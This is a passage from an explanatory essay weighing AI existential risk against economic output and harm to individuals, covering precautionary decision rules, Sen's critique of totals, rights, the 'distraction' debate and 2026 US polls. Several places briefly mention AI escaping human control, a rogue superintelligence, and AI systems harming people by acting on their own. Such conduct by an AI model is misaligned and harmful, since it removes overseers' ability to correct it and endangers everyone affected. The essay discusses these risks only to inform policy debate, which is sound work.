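The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to solve this problem in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call his paper "seminal" for the study of catastrophes. Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin would keep people from ever crossing a road. Gardiner recommends it only under four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls:

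1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to an outcome they can't accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

AI comes close to meeting the first condition, because estimates of the risk depend on personal judgment and people may not even have a full list of possible outcomes. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, suspects that many participants in the AI safety debate have too narrow a picture of how an existential threat could arise. Most researchers in the surveys gave the danger at least a 1% chance, so AI probably meets the fourth condition too, though Steven Pinker would disagree.

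The second condition is harder to meet. Someone who already lives comfortably might well care little about extra income, but a woman with incurable cancer cares a great deal about a cure. Gardiner's rule therefore gives a stronger reason to hold back AI that would mainly raise output than AI that would save lives, though the same system may do both.

The third condition is only partly met. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin helps only if caution rules it out. If a careless rival could still build superintelligence after governments slow their own companies, the worst outcome is extinction with or without the slowdown. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer the slowdown, even if it makes extinction much less likely.

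So AI doesn't clearly meet all of Gardiner's conditions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects his approach, arguing that people take precautions in too many ways for any single principle to capture. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a milder view, that people can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring other outcomes, even when they know the probabilities. This seems more useful for AI, because the patient's hope of a cure still counts.

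### Three ways to put existential risk first

"Existential risk comes first" could mean at least three rules. Under lexical priority, a government should choose whatever lowers existential risk most, and consider money and other lives only to break ties. Under a threshold rule, existential risk comes first only when a policy changes it by at least a set amount. For smaller changes, the government considers only the policy's other effects. Under weighting, the government adds up all the benefits and losses, and may count extinction as worse than the sum of the deaths.

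The table shows the result of applying each rule to the two-year slowdown. The threshold of 0.01 percentage points is invented. In the weighting column, one life equals $1 million and extinction gets no extra weight.

| Risk reduction | Lives saved in expectation | Lexical priority | Threshold rule | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | Slow down | Don't | Don't |
| 0.003 points | 250,000 | Slow down | Don't | Don't |
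| 0.012 points | 1 million | Slow down | Slow down | Don't |
| 0.1 points | 8.3 million | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down |

The first row is a strong reason to reject lexical priority, because the government would let 400,000 people die to save an average of eight. A supporter could answer that those eight stand for all the generations that would follow, but that answer uses Bostrom's numbers to give extinction a very large weight, whereas lexical priority would apply whatever the numbers were.

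Under lexical priority, economic and individual concerns would also hardly ever affect a decision. Nearly every policy has some effect on existential risk, and that effect would decide the matter however small it was. A school budget, for example, slightly changes how many people grow up to study AI safety.

The threshold rule avoids wasting lives on trivial reductions in risk, but its cutoff is arbitrary. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points automatically takes priority while one of 0.0099 counts for nothing, although they differ by only about 8,300 expected lives. Above the cutoff, the size of the loss no longer matters, so the rule would also allow a slowdown that killed 100 million people for a 0.01-point reduction that saves 830,000. A government could limit acceptable losses and vary the limit with the size of the reduction, but the rule would then be more or less a form of weighting.

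Weighting has no such edge, but people have to choose a weight. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the slowdown breaks even when it reduces the risk by 0.0019 points instead of 0.019. Thorstad's corrected figures imply a weight of roughly five to 120, depending on how dangerous later centuries are. Bostrom's imply a weight of more than a million, which is almost lexical priority in practice, because a one-in-a-billion reduction would again justify the slowdown.

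Weighting is the easiest of the three rules to defend, because it lets people rank existential risk very high and still identify precautions that do more harm than good. A threshold may still be a useful rule of thumb. For example, officials could decide not to act on claimed risk reductions that are too small for anyone to estimate.

### If the slowdown postpones a cure for aging

The 400,000 deaths assume that AI improves medicine gradually. Bostrom and others hope for much more. If there is a 10% chance that the slowdown delays, by two years, a technology that would end the roughly 62 million deaths that now happen each year, the expected loss is

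0.10 × 2 × 62 million = 12.4 million lives

This raises the break-even reduction by about 0.15 percentage points, to 0.17. A person who puts the existential risk at 5% would now need to believe that the slowdown removes about a thirtieth of it. The required share is more than two-fifths at the low end of a non-expert's range, 0.4%, and less than a hundredth at the high end, 25%.

The 10% is a generous assumption, because the technology would have to reach everyone in the world at once and prevent almost every death, including those from accidents and war. At 1%, it would add only 0.015 points.

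### If the slowdown makes things worse

A slowdown might also raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful country take the lead. Say an official thinks it has a 60% chance of lowering the existential risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 points

That is barely above the 0.019 needed when medicine improves gradually, and far below the 0.17 needed if there is a 10% chance that the slowdown would delay an end to nearly all deaths. At 55% to 45%, the reduction would be 0.01 points, which is below both thresholds. So confidence that a policy will reduce the risk rather than increase it can matter as much as the size of the risk.

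Under lexical priority, the official's decision would depend entirely on whether she thought the slowdown would reduce existential risk. She would have to support it, whatever the loss, if she thought it was 50.1% likely to help, and oppose it if she lowered that estimate to 49.9%. If speeding AI up seemed even slightly safer, she would have to do that, even if millions of people lost their jobs. This should alarm anyone who wants existential risk to come first in order to protect people from reckless AI development.

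### The case for putting growth before individuals

The second step of the ranking puts total output above AI's effects on particular people. The best argument for this is that growth pays for most of what individuals need. People in the richest countries typically live past 80, while in some of the poorest they live to about 55. Decades of fast growth helped some 800 million people in China escape extreme poverty. Growth also pays for armies, vaccines and research, including on AI safety.

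Small differences in growth also add up. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one that grows by 3.5% doubles in 20. If tax rates stay the same, the money available for hospitals and schools doubles eight years sooner in the faster-growing economy.

Growth may also need some protection from politics. A translator replaced by AI knows what she has lost and can complain to a newspaper or a member of parliament, while the many people who now get cheap translations each gain a little and may hardly notice. A government that responded only to visible losses might block one useful technology after another and eventually leave nearly everyone poorer.

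Economists often argue that if the winners gain more than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but this helps a translator who loses work to AI only if someone actually compensates her.

These are good reasons to care a lot about growth, but not to rank it above individual people, because they all concern what growth does for people's health, safety and income. If output doubled and everyone's life got worse, that growth would not be worth having. Output is at best a rough, sometimes misleading guide to how people are doing.

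### What totals hide

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen gave the example of the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed roughly three million people. By Sen's figures, the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up food prices, and rural laborers' wages hadn't kept up. Some historians think Sen underestimated how bad the harvest was. Still, an official who looked only at total food would have missed that many people could no longer afford to eat.

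Advanced AI could produce a milder version of the same problem if it pushes down wages while total output rises. People who live on their wages could then no longer afford things the economy produces in plenty. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2024) counts the fair sharing of AI's risks and benefits among the immediate problems AI raises.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argued that development should be judged by what people can do and be, such as living a long life, getting an education or taking part in politics. Income helps with these but doesn't guarantee them. He pointed out that men in the Indian state of Kerala had a better chance of reaching old age than Black men in the United States, who were many times richer. By this standard, anyone judging whether AI has made a country better off should ask whether people live longer, understand more and have more control over their lives,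 as well as how much the economy has grown.

### The same $1,000 for different people

Even if income were all that mattered, adding it up would be a poor way to measure well-being, because money is worth more to people who have less. With log utility, which values every doubling of income equally, an extra $1,000 improves a life by this much:

at an income of $10,000: ln(11,000 ÷ 10,000) = 0.095

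at an income of $100,000: ln(101,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.010

The poorer person benefits about ten times as much. With a gamma of 2 instead, she would benefit about 90 times as much.

A technology can therefore raise output while lowering total well-being. If an AI system raises the incomes of nine people from $100,000 to $101,000 and cuts a tenth person's income from $10,000 to $9,000, output rises by $8,000. On the log scale, the nine gain a total of 0.090 and the tenth loses 0.105, so total well-being falls. Taxing each of the nine $200 and giving the money to the tenth would leave all ten better off than before, but the market won't make that transfer on its own.

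The assessment of the two-year slowdown changes if it accounts for who loses the $1.2 trillion. If $1 million per life is the right figure when the losses fall on people with incomes of $10,000, it should be about $10 million when they fall on people with incomes of $100,000. The break-even risk reduction then drops from 0.019 to 0.006 points, although the loss of output is the same.

Prioritarians add that improving someone's life matters more the worse off that person is, a view the philosopher Derek Parfit made well known in the 1990s. Log utility measures how much $1,000 improves a life, while prioritarians give extra moral weight to the improvement itself. For example, an AI system might be able to give one more year of good health either to a man who has been ill since childhood or to a man who has always been well. If the year would be equally good for both, a utilitarian would have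 no reason to prefer either man, but a prioritarian would help the one who has been ill.

Prioritarian weights can also favor growth. A cheap AI tutor or medical adviser might do more for a poor village without a doctor than for anyone in New York, and a rule that protected well-paid jobs in rich countries by restricting such tools would hurt people who are much worse off. A prioritarian cares about who gains and who loses, which she can't determine from output or the number of jobs alone.

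### Where rights limit the sums

Log utility and prioritarian weights still let many small gains outweigh one large loss. In the AI system example, two more winners would make the total positive on the log scale. Many people think some losses shouldn't enter such a sum at all. A hospital may not take a healthy man's organs to save five patients. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which protect a person even when overriding her interests would benefit others overall.

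Rights don't protect people from every kind of loss. A translator whose customers move to a cheaper tool is harmed, but she had no right to their business. A person who loses disability payments because a faulty AI system classified him as healthy, and who has no way to appeal, has a much stronger complaint. Telling him that the system saved taxpayers money would not answer it. Individual concerns like his should come before economic ones, although the proposed order puts economic concerns first.

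Rights also limit what governments may do about existential risk. Under lexical priority, a state would be allowed to read everyone's messages and imprison AI researchers without trial if that lowered the risk by one in a billion. Few people who put existential risk first would accept this.

But rights that could never give way would be another form of lexical priority, with the same problems. Sen criticized Rawls for giving basic liberties complete precedence over economic needs, which can also be a matter of life and death. Most people accept quarantine during a deadly epidemic, although it takes away innocent people's freedom for weeks. A large and well-supported reduction in the risk of extinction, unlike a slightly higher growth rate, could justify similar restrictions, such as stopping a company from running a dangerous system it has spent years building.

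## Whether the concerns compete, and how the public ranks them

Ranking the concerns affects a decision only when addressing one means neglecting another. If a single law would protect people from both rogue AI and AI fraud, a government can pass it without deciding which danger matters more. Critics of the extinction debate think the concerns often compete, because officials who spend their time on superintelligence have less time for the harm AI already causes.

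### The distraction argument

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that it shouldn't be. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. In their view, making extinction a priority would therefore draw money and effort away from addressing mass surveillance, biased decisions and AI's effect on workers.

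They add that a rule meant to reduce one danger can make another worse. Limits on releasing AI models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading beyond anyone's control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies.

Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI, to help soon. They object only to ranking it so highly, and that objection depends on their view that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. A reader who puts the risk at 5% could agree that attention is limited but conclude that lesser harms distract from the risk of extinction.

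Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the popular version of the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

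For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. As evidence that politicians aren't distracted, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators also spent time on the bill he vetoed.

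Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, cleaning a model's training data might reduce bias but do nothing to control a superintelligence. Readers can judge the arguments on both sides without trusting the people who make them. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

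Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown during the extinction debate. But it might have grown faster without that debate. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on AI, all on present harms. If extinction takes four of those days, present harms get only six, and the critics are right. If public alarm leads the committee to spend 20 days on AI, eight of them on extinction, present harms get 12 days, two more than before. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses economists' terms for these two cases. Substitutes replace each other, as the topics do when the total stays at ten days, while an increase in one complement tends to raise demand for the other.

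### Testing the effect on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much impact it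 would have.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. It had more participants, so it deserves more weight, though it wasn't an exact repeat because it included no Britons.

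Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened. That is strange if "impact" means the number of deaths, since extinction would kill everyone, but some people may have used the top of the scale for anything very serious.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that people don't forget about deepfakes or discrimination as soon as they read about extinction. But while a person can rate both dangers highly, a research agency that funds one project may have to reject another, and the experiments don't show how the extinction debate affects budgets, legislative time or research funding. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of months of news coverage. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion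 of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and the experiments don't support a much stronger claim.

Warning about extinction may not be a very effective way to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners for AI safety may therefore gain from talking about present harms, even if extinction worries them most. But how well a message mobilizes people doesn't show how serious the danger is.

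### Measures that serve several concerns

Some precautions would reduce both existential risk and more ordinary harm, while others require trade-offs. The table gives a rough judgment of how five measures would affect each of the three concerns.

| Measure | Existential risk | Economic output | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI companies | Dangerous systems are harder to steal and less able to escape | Fewer break-ins, but higher spending on security | Better protection for private data |
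| Outside evaluation of new models | Testers may find dangerous abilities before release | Some products come out later | Testers can also look for bias and bad medical advice |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Officials get earlier warnings | Companies have more paperwork | People may learn that an AI system harmed them |
| Limits on open release | Fewer dangerous models spread beyond control | Less competition | Fewer free tools, and less outside scrutiny |
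| Slower frontier development | More time for safety research | Faster growth comes later | New medicines come later, but workers have more time to adjust |

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the first three are useful whatever a person's p(doom). Better security at OpenAI could have protected another company, and those controls would matter more with a far more capable system. A duty to report incidents might also have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the earlier warning signs.

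Measures like these take resources, and they don't automatically serve every concern. An evaluator who tests only whether a model can help design a virus won't discover that it wrongly rejects disability claims, so a law requiring outside evaluation would have to cover both kinds of test. Still, a person who puts the existential risk at 0.4% and one who puts it at 25% could both support such a law without agreeing on how to rank their concerns. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies.

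Slowing frontier development is different, because its main benefit depends on how large the risk is and how much the delay would reduce it. A delay could also help some people and harm others. A young programmer might welcome a few more years before AI can do her job, although the evidence that AI has already reduced junior hiring is mixed. A man with an incurable disease might die before AI helps produce a treatment. To decide whether to slow development, a government does need some view on how much each concern matters, and the ethical case supports giving existential risk heavy weight but not absolute priority.

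### What Americans want

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, surveyed 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, about two weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. NORC drew them from a panel it designed to represent the whole population, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right, and 8% said it is too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it is too fast.

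The warnings in September may not have changed many minds about the speed of AI development. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found that 63% held that view, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. Another 19% told Pew the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% weren't sure. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three ratings, so some of the 27% who chose "about right" may not have had a firm opinion.

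AP-NORC also asked how important it was for the US government to pursue several aims. About eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave one of these ratings to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy. About half gave one to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

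Respondents rated protecting workers, which is mostly an individual concern, level with human control and ahead of economic growth, so their ranking doesn't put existential risk first, the economy second and individual people third. But "human control" covers more than existential risk. One person may have pictured machines overthrowing humanity, and another a self-driving truck that its owner can't stop. Respondents also rated each aim separately, so someone could call control and jobs equally important and still sacrifice one for the other if a law forced her to choose.

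FAI's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 post by a pollster, describes a question that made voters choose which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI escaping human control. They leaned toward the economy. Many of them were probably thinking about their own jobs, so even this result doesn't show that they rank total output above individual people.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted September 16 to 18 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. It found that Americans want to slow AI development, but very few want to stop it altogether. They are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. Most fear that AI models will harm people by acting on their own, but even more fear that people will use AI to do harm. The Quinnipiac poll found the same order of concern, although 73% of its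 respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In the poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. Asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose developing AI "safely and responsibly" and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Few people would choose the opposite of safe and responsible, and the phrase could cover anything from fake videos to extinction, so the 55% is a better guide to how many people would support a slowdown.

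Even that figure doesn't show how much people would give up for a slowdown. Someone who calls a slowdown a good thing might change her mind if it delayed a cancer treatment by two years. Others might want a longer slowdown if they thought the risk of extinction was 10%. Pollsters could test this by describing a slowdown's length and its effects on medicine, income and the risk of extinction, then varying the numbers between respondents. Such a poll would help with the dispute between Bostrom and Häggström over whether ordinary people would risk extinction for much longer lives.

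### What opinion polls can settle

Polls can show which risks people are willing to accept and what they would want in return, but not how large the risks are. For example, 73% of Americans say they are concerned about human survival, but that doesn't make extinction more likely than if 20% had said so.

Much of the public's worry about AI probably comes from the experts, so it isn't additional evidence of the danger. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

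How much risk to accept is a question of values, and officials can learn from a good poll when their own tolerance for risk differs from the public's. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, but far more Americans think a slowdown would be good than bad.

### Consent to a shared risk

A few company executives and political leaders will largely decide whether to build superintelligence, but the risk of extinction falls on everyone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Refusing to use a chatbot wouldn't protect him from a system someone else built.

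People usually accept a government's decisions about shared risks because they have some influence over the government and some trust in it. That trust is weak on AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (May 2026) found that two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy certainly or probably wouldn't ensure appropriate use. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither major party on AI.

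American opinion also leaves out the 96% of people who live outside the United States. They may weigh the risks and benefits differently, and they would have no say even if Americans voted unanimously to build superintelligence.

Asking everyone to consent would be impossible, and it would give each person a veto, so someone afraid of extinction could block a launch and someone dying of cancer could block a delay. Some kind of collective decision is unavoidable, and a majority vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to the companies. One reason to demand broader agreement for a launch than for a pause is that voters can end a pause they regret, while nobody can undo extinction. But a pause isn't fully reversible either, since people who die waiting for a treatment won't benefit when the pause ends.

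Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Voters who rely on reports like theirs can't judge the risk they are taking. Outside evaluation and incident reporting would therefore make AI safer and help the public decide.
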